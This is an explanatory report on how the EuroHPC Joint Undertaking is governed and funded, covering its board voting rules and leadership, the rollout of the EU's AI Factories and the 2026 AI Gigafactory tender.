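# Leadership of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking and the EU's AI Factories

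## What EuroHPC is and who runs it

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is the EU body that buys supercomputers for Europe and allocates computing time on them. It was set up in 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. By July 2026 it had bought twelve supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), and was overseeing 19 AI Factories, which are publicly funded centres that offer AI computing time and support. That month it opened a tender for up to seven AI Gigafactories, which are much larger sites.

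A joint undertaking is a legal body under EU law in which the EU, states and private members fund and run a programme together, so no single person is in charge. The Executive Director, Anders Dam Jensen, signs the contracts, but a board of government representatives decides which ones. The European Commission holds half the votes on that board.

### Supercomputers and AI chips

A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors on a network fast enough for them to work on one problem at once. Engineers rate it by how many calculations it can do per second. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, can do more than a billion billion, which makes it Europe's first "exascale" machine. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER ranked among the world's ten most powerful systems in November 2026. A second exascale machine, Alice Recoque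 in France, is due in 2027.

For most of their history, supercomputers have run scientific simulations. A weather model, for instance, divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes. The computer uses the laws of physics to calculate how temperature, pressure and wind in each box will change over the next few minutes. It then passes the results between neighbouring boxes and calculates the next step. Rounding errors would build up over thousands of steps, so simulations usually use 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen significant digits.

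Training an AI model is a different kind of work. A language model is a list of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, the computer feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its prediction of each next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this for weeks or months. Nearly all the arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a few digits of precision are enough.

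Inference means running a trained model, with its weights fixed, to answer queries. One answer takes little computing, though a popular model has to produce answers day and night. An operator can spread inference over many sites, but a large training run is much harder to split up because thousands of chips have to exchange results every few seconds.

An AI accelerator is a chip built for this low-precision multiplication. Most accelerators descend from graphics chips (GPUs). Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, does roughly a thousand trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about a fifteenth of that on 64-bit numbers. The TOP500, the usual world ranking of supercomputers, uses a 64-bit test, so a high rank is a poor guide to how fast a machine can train AI models.

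Sites use different generations of chip, so counting chips alone would mislead. The "H100-equivalent" expresses AI capacity as the number of H100s that would match it. A site with 40,000 chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100, has 100,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because the result depends on the numerical precision used to compare the chips, and it leaves out memory and the network, either of which can slow a training run.

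### Why the EU pools the money, and how much

EU governments were already spending on supercomputers separately. The Council of the European Union argued in *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) for coordinating that spending, so that the EU would have machines that matched the size of its economy and its researchers and companies could use them wherever they were based. The Council also wanted joint orders to help European suppliers, who could develop their technology for these machines and then sell it elsewhere. A joint undertaking suited this purpose because it can combine money from the EU, member and non-member states, and the private sector, and then buy and run the machines itself.

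A first regulation created EuroHPC in 2018. EuroHPC became responsible for its own operations and budget on 24 September 2020 (ETP4HPC, *The EuroHPC JU is now running under its own steam*). The 2021 regulation replaced the first one and set EuroHPC to run until the end of 2033. EuroHPC's money comes from the EU's 2021–2027 budget, and the years after that are for finishing grants and running the machines. Amendments in 2024 and 2026 added the AI Factories and then the AI Gigafactories, along with a larger role in quantum technology.

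Three EU programmes fund EuroHPC. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets the current funding ceilings. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, a presentation by Wood, EuroHPC's head of strategy and governance, gives the earlier ceilings and shows what each programme pays for.

| EU programme | Earlier ceiling | Ceiling since January 2026 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
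| Digital Europe | €1.98 billion | €2.14 billion | Machines, shared access to them, skills |
| Horizon Europe | €0.90 billion | €1.66 billion | Research on technology and applications |
| Connecting Europe Facility | €0.20 billion | €0.32 billion | Fast data links |
| Total | €3.08 billion | €4.12 billion | |

Most of the extra billion is for research, including €160 million for quantum research. The total includes up to €92 million for EuroHPC's administration. It covers only the EU's share, and the states have to contribute at least as much. The EU may also add funds beyond the ceiling if other members match them, which matters for the gigafactories.

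### The chain of decision

The Commission drafts changes to EuroHPC's mandate, and the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the 27 EU governments meet, adopts them. The European Parliament gives only an opinion. Adoption can be very quick. For the 2026 amendment, the Council opened a written vote on 15 January and closed it the next day with every delegation in favour, according to its *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026).

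Within that mandate, the Governing Board decides on policy, funding and procurement. The Commission and each Participating State send one representative. EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* currently lists 39 states: the 27 EU members plus Albania, Canada, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Canada was the last to join, on 30 October 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). Other sources give lower counts because countries keep joining. Wood's presentation has 36, and a March 2026 slide deck, *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), has 37.

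Both slide decks also misleadingly put three "Private Members" on the board. These are industry associations, listed in a job advertisement by EuroHPC JU (2023) as ETP4HPC for supercomputing, BDVA/DAIRO for data and AI, and QuIC for quantum technology. Under the statutes annexed to the 2021 regulation, their chairs may attend board meetings and speak but not vote. The associations have more influence earlier in the process, because they draft the research agenda on which the yearly work programme is based. They may also appoint up to half the members of two of the three advisory groups.

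EuroHPC has three advisory groups of twelve members each, but only the board votes. The groups cover research and innovation, infrastructure, and quantum technologies, the last of which was added in 2026. AI has no group of its own, so the infrastructure group advises on the AI Factories alongside its other work. In June 2026 the groups elected their chairs: Maike Gilliot of the French research body CEA, Walter Lioen of the Dutch computing centre SURF, and Eleni Diamanti of the French research agency CNRS (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The advisers are experts, but some work for organisations with a stake in EuroHPC's decisions. SURF is to host a EuroHPC quantum computer, and the quantum group's vice-chair, Martin Knufinke, works for Bull, which builds supercomputers. EuroHPC openly describes the advisers as representing users and technology suppliers.

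A hosting entity is a national computing centre, such as CINECA in Bologna, that houses and operates a EuroHPC supercomputer. EuroHPC signs a hosting agreement with each centre and monitors how it runs the machine. The board sets the conditions for using the EU's share of the computing time, and a committee of independent experts helps EuroHPC allocate that time among applicants.

### How the board votes

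The statutes require the board to seek consensus first. If the board can't reach consensus, the Commission casts 50% of the votes as a single block, and who holds the other half depends on the subject of the vote.

| Subject of the vote | Who holds the states' half | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, the Executive Director, conditions of access | All Participating States, equally | Commission plus at least half of the states' votes |
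| Plans for buying machines, choice of hosting entities | EU members only | Commission plus 55% of EU members with 65% of their population |
| Launching a tender, choosing the winning bid, selling or handing over a machine | States that pay for that machine, in proportion to what they have committed | 75% of all votes |
| Research, skills, data links | All Participating States, then EU members only | Commission plus 55% of all states' votes, then the same majority as for machine plans |

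When the states vote by equal shares or by financial contribution, absent members still count toward the total. The Commission therefore needs 20 of the 39 states to appoint or dismiss a director. Canada's vote on the director counts as much as Germany's, but Canada has no say in where the next supercomputer goes.

Votes depend on financial contributions only for decisions in the third row of the table. Payments in kind, such as running costs that the host bears, count there only if an independent expert has certified them in advance. If one country provides all the national money for a machine, it holds all of the states' half of the votes. Neither it nor the Commission can reach 75% alone, so each has a veto. If several countries share the cost, the Commission needs the support of countries that provide at least half of the national money. A state that defaults on its contributions loses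 its vote until it pays. The 2026 amendment extends the member-state rule to most decisions on gigafactories, and the weighted rule to their public oversight bodies.

Under all of these rules, the board needs the Commission's support to pass anything, but the Commission cannot pass anything alone. Because the board seeks consensus first, the percentages probably matter most as a measure of which members can refuse to agree without being outvoted.

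### The people

Anders Dam Jensen has been Executive Director since September 2020. The job is mostly buying and running large systems for demanding users, which he had also done in his earlier career. After degrees in engineering and business at the Technical University of Denmark, he worked on hardware and software for about ten years, including early Wi-Fi technology at the American company Symbol Technologies. He then became IT director of Cargolux, the Luxembourg cargo airline, and helped turn its IT department into a separate company, CHAMP Cargosystems. In 2011 he moved to NATO, where he ran information and communication services, including one of the largest classified networks in Europe, according to EuroHPC JU's *Anders Dam JENSEN*.

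His formal powers are managerial. He represents EuroHPC in law, carries out its budget, signs grants and procurement contracts, and leads the staff. He also drafts the annual work programme and budget, which gives him some influence over what the board considers. He attends board meetings but has no vote. The board can closely limit his discretion. According to a decision published by EuroHPC JU, in December 2024 the board approved a model hosting agreement for the new AI machines and asked him to conclude one with each centre it had chosen, but required its own approval for any departure from the model.

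Jensen's official biography gives no end date for his term. Under the current statutes, a director serves four years, and the board may extend the term once, on a proposal from the Commission, by up to four more. A director whose term has been extended may not compete for the post again. Jensen started in September 2020 and was still in office in June 2026, which implies an extension. His term can therefore run until September 2028 at the latest, but it could end sooner because the extension may be shorter than the maximum and he took office under the 2018 rules.

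There is no public sign of a search for a successor. A search would have to start with an open selection procedure, from which the Commission proposes a list of candidates to the board. If the post fell vacant in the meantime, the Commission could put one of its own officials in charge.

Rafał Duczmal, a physicist by training who has spent his career on Polish participation in EU research programmes, chairs the board. He advised on the drafting of the regulation that created EuroHPC and sat on the board for Poland from its first meeting in November 2018. The board elected him chair in October 2023 to succeed Herbert Zeisel, as EuroHPC JU (2023) announced, and re-elected him in 2025 for another two years, according to EuroHPC JU's *Press releases*. The statutes allow only one extension, so he should step down in 2027. The chair convenes and moderates the meetings and speaks for the board outside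 them. Mariusz Sterzel now holds Poland's seat, so Duczmal appears to preside without a national vote.

The vice-chair has more power than the chair. By statute, the post goes to the Commission's representative, who casts the EU's 50% of the votes. The current vice-chair is Thomas Skordas, a senior official in the Commission's digital department.

Political responsibility lies with Henna Virkkunen, the Finnish Commissioner in charge of technology policy and an Executive Vice-President of the Commission. She has no seat on the board, but exerts influence through the position Skordas takes there and the Commission's right to propose new rules and funding.

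### A cancelled tender

A small case from November 2026 shows how the board works. Since 2024 EuroHPC has been trying to buy an "industrial-grade" supercomputer, a mid-range machine for companies that need stronger security and confidentiality guarantees than a research system offers. It first planned an EU contribution of €12.2 million for at least one such machine, according to DatacenterDynamics' *EuroHPC JU launches call to host new industrial supercomputers*. The call for hosts and private partners, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Expression of Interest for the selection of consortia* (2024), closed that April.

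An Italian consortium named INNOVATE had won by December 2024, as one of its members announced in IFAB's *Innovate* (2024). CINECA was to host the machine in Bologna, and the partners included the motorway operator Autostrade per l'Italia, the gas network company Snam and the insurer Unipol. EuroHPC did not invite suppliers to bid until July 2026, nineteen months later, with bids due on 8 September. The total budget was now €11.6 million, of which the EU would pay 35%, about €4.1 million, and the industrial partners the rest.

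In decision 61, dated 17 November 2026, EuroHPC JU's board cancelled the INNOVATE tender, and no supplier got the contract. Decision 63, which has the same date, approved a call for tenders for "an industrial grade supercomputer". Both decisions appear in *Documents*, EuroHPC JU's public list of its papers.

It is unclear why the board did this. The titles give no reason, and EuroHPC does not seem to have given one elsewhere. Public buyers usually cancel at this stage because no acceptable bid has come in under the budget or because they want to change the specification, and either could be the reason here. The new tender suggests that the board still wants a machine of this kind and that the problem was with the bids or the terms. €11.6 million also looks low for a system meant to handle everything from language models to climate modelling, but that is a guess. The new title omits the name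 INNOVATE, so it does not show whether the Italian consortium is still the partner.

The case also exposes a gap in the voting rules. Votes on launching a tender are allocated according to the states' contributions to the machine, but in this case the announced money came from the EU and from companies, and the article on voting has no formula for a machine that no state has helped to pay for. The gap may never have concerned anyone, since only €4.1 million of EU money was involved.

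## How the AI Factories work

EuroHPC bought its first supercomputers mainly for scientists. Some scientists trained AI models on them, and companies could apply for time too, but AI was not among EuroHPC's legal objectives until Regulation 2024/1732 added it.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in her 2023 State of the Union address that European start-ups would be able to train AI models on the EU's supercomputers. The Commission proposed the amendment in January 2024, the Council adopted it on 17 June, and it took effect on 9 July. On 25 July the Governing Board added AI Factories to its plans for the year, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking amends its Work Programme* (2024).

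The new mandate let EuroHPC buy supercomputers designed for AI, or upgrade older ones, and pay for training and technical help for their users. The intended users are start-ups, other small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and researchers.

### From application to machine

EuroHPC opened two calls for hosts on 10 September 2024. One was for centres whose EuroHPC machine could already train large models, so they needed money only for services. The other was for centres that wanted a new or upgraded machine. Both calls stayed open until the end of 2025, and EuroHPC assessed applications in batches. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls* (2024) puts the EU's maximum contribution at €200 million per machine, which EuroHPC could raise if funds remained, and €15 million per factory for up to three years of services.

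The board chose 19 sites in three rounds, which EuroHPC JU (2025) lists by country.

| Round | Countries | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Finland, Germany (Stuttgart), Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain (Barcelona), Sweden | 7 |
| March 2025 | Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany (Jülich), Poland (Poznań), Slovenia | 6 |
| October 2025 | Czechia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Poland (Kraków), Romania, Spain (Galicia) | 6 |

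After choosing a site, EuroHPC signs a hosting agreement with the centre and runs a tender for the machine. For example, CSC, the Finnish national computing centre, applied with partners from Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland to host LUMI-AI in Kajaani, and the board chose them in December 2024. EuroHPC opened the tender in May 2025 and announced a contract with Bull on 31 August 2026. The price is €387.8 million, including installation and maintenance, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). EuroHPC pays half, €193.9 million, and the six countries pay the rest. EuroHPC's share is just under the limit for one machine and almost a quarter of the €800 million that the 2024 calls offered for all the machines.

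The whole project costs more than that, about €612 million according to Digi.no's *Norge betaler 220 millioner for tre prosent av finsk superdatamaskin*. The article doesn't itemise the difference, which probably includes the building and the running costs. Norway is paying €20.4 million for a little over 3% of the machine. The best argument for pooling the money is how much computing power even this small share provides. It will give Norwegian users more than they get from Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026).

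LUMI-AI will have ten times the AI capacity of the existing LUMI supercomputer but less than twice its capacity for scientific simulations. The LUMI project explains that new chips have improved far more at AI work than at high-precision arithmetic. The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* notes that the supplier, Bull, belongs to the French state, while the accelerators come from the American company AMD.

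The machine is due to enter service in the second half of 2027, at least two and a half years after the board chose the site. Meanwhile, the LUMI AI Factory has been using the old LUMI to help companies since April 2025.

### Antennas and the total budget

In October 2025 EuroHPC also selected 13 AI Factory Antennas. An Antenna is a national support office that gives its users remote access to an AI Factory in another country. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*, for example, the British Antenna works with Stuttgart and the Slovak one with Austria. Antennas let a country join the network without paying for its own supercomputer.

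The first seven factories were backed by €1.5 billion of EU and national money, DatacenterDynamics reported. By March 2026 the total for all the factories and Antennas was €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). *The European Union's AI Factories*, a policy brief by Lemke and Schneider (2025) for the think tank interface, says €10 billion has already been invested in AI Factories. EuroHPC's slides use that figure for AI Factories and supercomputing infrastructure together from 2021 to 2027, so €2.6 billion is the better measure of the programme.

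### Which machines are running

An AI Factory can open long before its supercomputer arrives. Of the 19 factories, 15 are to get a new supercomputer and the one in Barcelona is to get a major upgrade. The other three rely on JUPITER in Germany, DAEDALUS in Greece and Alice Recoque in France, which EuroHPC had planned separately. The table shows how far each had got by late November 2026.

| Stage | Machines |
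|---|---|
| Running | JUPITER (Jülich), DAEDALUS (Greece) |
| Ordered | Alice Recoque (France), MareNostrum 5 upgrade (Barcelona), HammerHAI (Stuttgart), LUMI-AI (Finland), probably the Italian and Swedish machines |
| Bidding closed between March and June 2026 | MeluXina-AI (Luxembourg), AI:AT (Austria), Discoverer++ (Bulgaria) |
| Tender approved | PIAST (Poznań) |
| In preparation when last reported | Slovenia and the six sites chosen in October 2025 |

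DAEDALUS is the newest of the running machines. The Greek prime minister attended its inauguration on 19 October 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC signed the Barcelona contract in January 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5’s AI Capabilities*, 2026) and the Stuttgart contract in March (EuroHPC JU, 2026). At the end of August, Jensen counted six contracts for new AI machines without listing them. The second row lists the machines those contracts probably cover, because in June IT-Online had already included the Italian and Swedish systems among those using Nvidia hardware. The bidding dates come from EuroHPC's tender notices for MeluXina-AI (2026), AI:AT (2026) and Discoverer++ (2026), and one of those machines may have reached the contract stage since.

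None of the 15 new supercomputers appears to be in service yet. Several factories use older machines instead, such as Leonardo in Bologna, which received an upgrade called LISA in June 2026.

PIAST has one of the longest gaps between opening and hardware. The board chose the site in March 2025, and Poznan University of Technology's *Grand Opening of the AI Factory* describes the ceremony the partners held that year. EuroHPC JU did not list the board's approval of a tender for the supercomputer until 17 November 2026. If PIAST takes as long as LUMI-AI from tender to first users, its machine will open in 2029. It could be faster, since LUMI-AI also needed a new data centre.

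### JUPITER

JUPITER is by far the largest machine in the programme yet. Its main section has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 superchips, according to Lemke and Schneider. Each joins a general-purpose processor to a single accelerator of the same generation as the H100, so JUPITER has roughly 24,000 H100-equivalents. In March 2026 EuroHPC JU was planning AI Gigafactories with more than 100,000 AI processors each, over four times as many as JUPITER. Lemke and Schneider put xAI's Colossus, a private American site, at 200,000 AI chips in October 2025.

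EuroHPC JU announced that JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in the November 2026 TOP500. AI developers get only part of its capacity. According to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*, JUPITER is used to train language models and also to simulate the global climate, new materials and the human heart.

### Who gets computing time

EuroHPC and the host divide a machine's time according to what each has paid, so each will allocate half of LUMI-AI's time. Users apply for a share. Start-ups, SMEs and researchers pay nothing. JUPITER's host also offers pay-per-use time.

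EuroHPC has separate routes for companies, for AI research and for traditional simulations. A "GPU hour" is one accelerator running for one hour. The table combines details from Lemke and Schneider with those in EuroHPC's March 2026 slides.

| Route | For | Allocation | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies trying out a machine | Access to one section of it | 2 working days |
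| Fast Lane | Companies | Up to 50,000 GPU hours, for at most 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies | Over 50,000 GPU hours, for 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days |
| AI for science | Researchers and joint EU projects | Fixed amount for 12 months | About 1 month |
| Regular | Large simulations | 12 months | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | The largest simulations | 12 months | 6 months |

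The Fast Lane limit of 50,000 GPU hours, spread over three months, is enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously. A start-up could use this to adapt an existing model to its own data, but not to train a large model from scratch.

The simulation routes are slow partly because outside scientists review each proposal and EuroHPC accepts applications only twice a year. A selection group for industrial projects decides on companies' proposals instead. EuroHPC has said that LUMI-AI and the Stuttgart machine are mainly for start-ups and SMEs and that researchers will also have access, but it has not announced what percentage of the time each group will get. On JUPITER and the older machines, AI and simulation projects compete for the same hours.

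### What the usage figures show

By January 2026, EuroHPC had awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*. A node hour is one hour of running a node, which is one of the many computers inside a supercomputer.

These totals can't show whether the AI Factories are working. They start in December 2021, more than three years before the first factories opened, and they combine companies with researchers and AI with simulations. They can't be converted into GPU hours, because two thirds of the nodes in EuroHPC's machines at the time had no accelerators. They cover the time EuroHPC awarded, which may differ from the time people used. They also can't show how far demand exceeds supply without the number of rejected applications.

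The totals also leave out a lot of activity. According to the LUMI project, the existing LUMI supercomputer alone has supported more than 4,600 projects, about twice EuroHPC's count for all its machines. LUMI's figure is probably higher because it includes projects that received computing time from the host countries' own share. A proper account of the AI Factories would need to combine EuroHPC's share with the host countries' and report companies separately.

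The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, had already complained about this kind of gap in a 2024 report on the EU's AI policy. The report criticised vague investment targets and weak monitoring, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. It came out before the AI Factories existed, but it applies to them fairly well. The court has since approved the 2024 accounts of all the EU's joint undertakings, according to ERA Portal Austria's *ECA report gives green light to Joint Undertakings* (2025). This is reassuring about the bookkeeping, but it does not show that start-ups are getting useful computing time.

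### Criticisms

The most common complaint is that the EU has spread its money over too many places. JUPITER has 24,000 accelerators, but MeluXina-AI is to have just over 2,100, according to EuroHPC JU. The second Polish factory, Gaia, is to have a little over 1,000, according to W.Media's *€70 Million Gaia AI Factory to be established in Poland* (2026). A large training run needs its chips close together, so ten small machines can't replace one big one. Lemke and Schneider studied the first 13 factories and say that most are generalists. Nine cover at least five industries each, and only Stuttgart concentrates entirely on its region's strengths, engineering and manufacturing. Only the factories near Paris and in Barcelona are in or close to a major centre of AI talent.

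Smaller sites are a reasonable choice in some ways. Most start-ups don't need thousands of chips, and a local office that speaks their language may be more useful to them than a bigger machine abroad. Governments are also more willing to pay for a computer in their own country. But six countries agreed to share LUMI-AI, and the Antennas provide local support without local hardware. Spreading the computers across smaller sites therefore looks more like a political compromise than a technical choice. It does little harm to companies with small jobs, but it rules out the largest training runs at most sites.

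Procurement is slow, too. When EuroHPC chose the first seven sites in December 2024, it expected to deploy them in 2025, according to an announcement reproduced by the Institute of Physics Belgrade. Barcelona and Kajaani opened in April 2025, but with the machines they already had. LUMI-AI's tender alone took 15 months, a long time when a new generation of chips appears every year or two.

The delay does less harm than it might seem, because LUMI-AI could not have started much earlier. Builders began converting a former paper mill for it in January 2026 and expect to finish in spring 2027, according to the LUMI project. The machine will also use a newer generation of AMD chips. But neither point helps companies that need the capacity now, and the prospect of better chips could always justify waiting longer.

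Lemke and Schneider mainly criticize how companies get access. A commercial cloud customer can rent more chips within minutes and keep them for as long as it pays. An AI Factory user has to apply, receives a fixed amount of time and has to apply again after twelve months at most. This suits research projects, which run for a limited time, but suits a growing company poorly, especially once it has customers who expect its model to be available at any hour. Lemke and Schneider conclude that companies will mostly use the factories for prototypes and for adapting existing models, and recommend helping successful users move to commercial clouds.

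For public supercomputing, though, a decision in two to ten working days is very quick, and the computing time is free. LUMI-AI should also be easier for companies to use, because it will keep different customers' work separate and let their software connect to it directly. These changes make the machine more like a cloud service, but they don't remove the limit on how long an allocation lasts, which is the harder problem for a business.

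Another worry is that AI will push out the scientists for whom EuroHPC built its first machines. Total computing capacity is growing, so scientists could lose part of their share and still have more time than before. LUMI-AI, for example, will nearly double LUMI's simulation capacity. The risk is greater on the older machines, where AI Factory users have been competing with scientists since 2025 and will do so until the new systems arrive, so each procurement delay prolongs the competition. Whether scientists have lost time is unknown, because EuroHPC's totals don't separate AI hours from simulation hours. Lemke and Schneider think the factories serve researchers best, because universities and research institutes make up most of the consortia and the factories grew out of research infrastructure.

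## How the AI Gigafactory tender works

An AI Gigafactory is to have at least three times the AI capacity of JUPITER. Private companies will build and run it. The EU and the states promise only to buy computing time once the site is running.

### From InvestAI to the tender

Von der Leyen announced InvestAI in February 2025, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of public and private money for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. EuroHPC asked for expressions of interest by 20 June 2025 and received 76. At that point, according to its draft slides, it expected to open the official call in the last quarter of 2025 and offer grants of up to 35%.

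EuroHPC had no legal power to support gigafactories, so the Commission proposed an amendment in July 2025. The Council of the EU adopted it in January 2026 as Regulation 2026/150, which sets the minimum size of a gigafactory. In a version published before adoption, the Council expected the next frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) to need three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factories have.

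EuroHPC JU then planned the call for February 2026 or later. It finally opened on 30 July.

### Two sizes of site

The tender has one lot for medium sites and one for large sites. The table combines the specifications in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) with the list of countries in Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Capacity is in H100-equivalents.

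| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum capacity, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
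| Main participating states | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

A consortium has 18 months from signing the contract to open the first phase. It then has another 12 months to reach full size, but that period starts only when more public money becomes available. Without that money, a Lot 1 site could stay at 25,000 H100-equivalents, barely more than JUPITER has, unless its owners pay for the expansion themselves.

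The minimums can also be met with fewer chips than the stated numbers, because EuroHPC counts each new chip as several H100s. One Nvidia Rubin chip counts as 7.27 H100s, so about 10,300 Rubins would meet the 75,000 minimum. That is less than half the number of chips in JUPITER. EuroHPC calculates these scores from a chip's memory bandwidth and its speed at several levels of numerical precision. It gives 22.5% of the weight to 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 has no hardware for. Developers use 4-bit numbers mostly for inference, so the scores probably exaggerate how much faster new chips are at training.

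A bid can cover one or more sites in one or more countries. At least one site must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents on its own. In a single-country bid, the EU buys computing time only from the largest site. In a cross-border bid, it buys from one site per country. It splits its money equally between sites that reach the 75,000 threshold, or in proportion to capacity if only one does.

### Entry conditions and scoring

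Every bid needs a coordinator that is based in the EU and controlled by EU companies or citizens. To assess control, EuroHPC considers veto rights, board appointments and financial ties as well as majority ownership. The coordinator must actually lead the project. Other members can come from a long list of countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates.

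Together, the members need an average annual turnover above €200 million and recent experience of building and running a data centre of at least 5 MW. These are low requirements for a site that has to reach 120 MW, and the scoring is the main test of competence. Experts first assess technical quality, impact and finances, and reject any bid that scores below 60 out of 100. EuroHPC then combines that score with the size of the site, the services and the price. Multiplying the weights gives each criterion's share of the final score.

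| Criterion | Share of final score |
|---|---|
| Price of computing time | 25% |
| Technical quality | 20% |
| Financial feasibility | 20% |
| Size of the site | 12.5% |
| Services for public users | 12.5% |
| Impact, including sovereignty | 10% |

The cheapest bid in each lot gets full marks for price, and the others lose points in proportion. EuroHPC adjusts prices for chip performance, so offering old chips at a low hourly rate gives a bidder no advantage. Bids that pass but don't win go on a reserve list for at least a year, in case more funding becomes available.

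### The money

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the 2026 regulation let the EU and the states either contribute to the building costs or commit to buying computing time, which is called off-take. EuroHPC's early guidance would have let each consortium choose, but the tender allows only off-take.

Under off-take, the consortium has to finance construction itself. Public payments start when the site passes a technical audit and run for five years at a price agreed in advance. This protects taxpayers if a site is late or never opens. The consortium can show lenders that it has a guaranteed customer.

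The EU can pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, which covers chips, storage, networks, software and cooling for the machines, but not the building or the electricity. The states must at least match the EU's share. On €3 billion of computing infrastructure, the EU would pay up to €510 million, and an equal contribution from the states would bring public funding to €1.02 billion. Only a Lot 2 site could receive €510 million from the EU, because EU payments to a Lot 1 site are capped at €500 million over both phases. The Lot 2 site would need both phases to receive that amount, since the EU pays at most €200 million in the first.

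The EU has committed only €1 billion so far, split unevenly over seven sites. At an EU share of 17%, a Lot 1 site needs about €590 million of computing infrastructure to draw its full €100 million, and a Lot 2 site needs about €1.18 billion to draw €200 million. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion in all. A Lot 2 site is guaranteed €400 million of public money, half from the EU and half from the state, which is at most a tenth of that cost.

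The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments and the Parliament are still negotiating. The programme's headline figure also relies on this money. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) predicts more than €20 billion of private investment, and press reports added the public money to get about €30 billion. The forecast seems to assume that every site is built and draws its maximum, since €5 billion is 17% of €29.4 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, noted that little of this money was committed.

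Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, thinks the gigafactories look more like a subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional public resource, which is partly right. The public gets computing time for its money, so only what it pays above the market price is a subsidy. Competition between bidders should keep the price down at first. But the first contract fixes the price for five years, and computing usually gets cheaper, so the public could end up paying more than the market price. In second-phase contracts, 80% of the price follows inflation and cloud rental rates and 20% stays fixed, so if rental rates halved and there was no inflation, the public price would fall by 40%.

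In the first phase, half of the public buyers' computing time at Lot 1 sites and 40% at Lot 2 sites is for ready-made services, such as access to existing models, aimed at public administrations and small companies. The rest is for developing and running models. A consortium must make its best efforts to free up one large block of chips for a big training run, but does not have to guarantee one.

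### Who chooses the winners

EuroHPC's Governing Board makes the award, and governments hold half its votes. Yet before the call, EuroHPC JU told governments that they "will not have any role in the evaluation and selection process".

EuroHPC asks governments to pledge money before they know who will win, because if they picked the winners, their payments could count as state aid and need separate approval. Under EU law, money counts as state aid only if, among other conditions, a state is responsible for the decision to grant it. A government also may not restrict its pledge to single-country bids, because that would give it some control over who gets paid.

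Five to seven technical experts and three to six financial experts then assess the bids. The Executive Director uses their results to rank the bids for each lot, and can suggest changes to the experts' order. The board approves the final selection. So the two statements are compatible if "evaluation and selection" means scoring and ranking the bids, and the board acts as an EU body when it confirms the result.

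The separation is weaker than the guidance suggests. The specifications give the board the "final selection", and the award procedure doesn't require governments to abstain on bids from their own country. Governments can also veto sites in their own country, because EuroHPC cannot sign a contract without the host state's money. A state may decide to fund only its highest-ranked bid. Governments also lobby openly. *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren* (2026) reported that the German government was pressing for an award on the day the call opened. Still, changing the ranking without a good reason would be risky, since a losing bidder could go to the EU's General Court.

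### The bids so far

Lot 2 closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC doesn't appear to have announced how many bids it received.

Bids for both lots were originally due on 12 November. In October EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that it did so after receiving no offers. The lack of offers proves little, because the article came out three weeks before the original deadline and bidders have little reason to submit a 300-page bid early.

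On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 to give states time to finish their budgets and submit their financial commitments. This delay is more worrying than the previous one because it suggests that some of the states backing medium-sized sites had not secured their share of the funding. For technical reasons, EuroHPC also cancelled every draft and bid already in the system, so Lot 2 bidders had four weeks to submit again.

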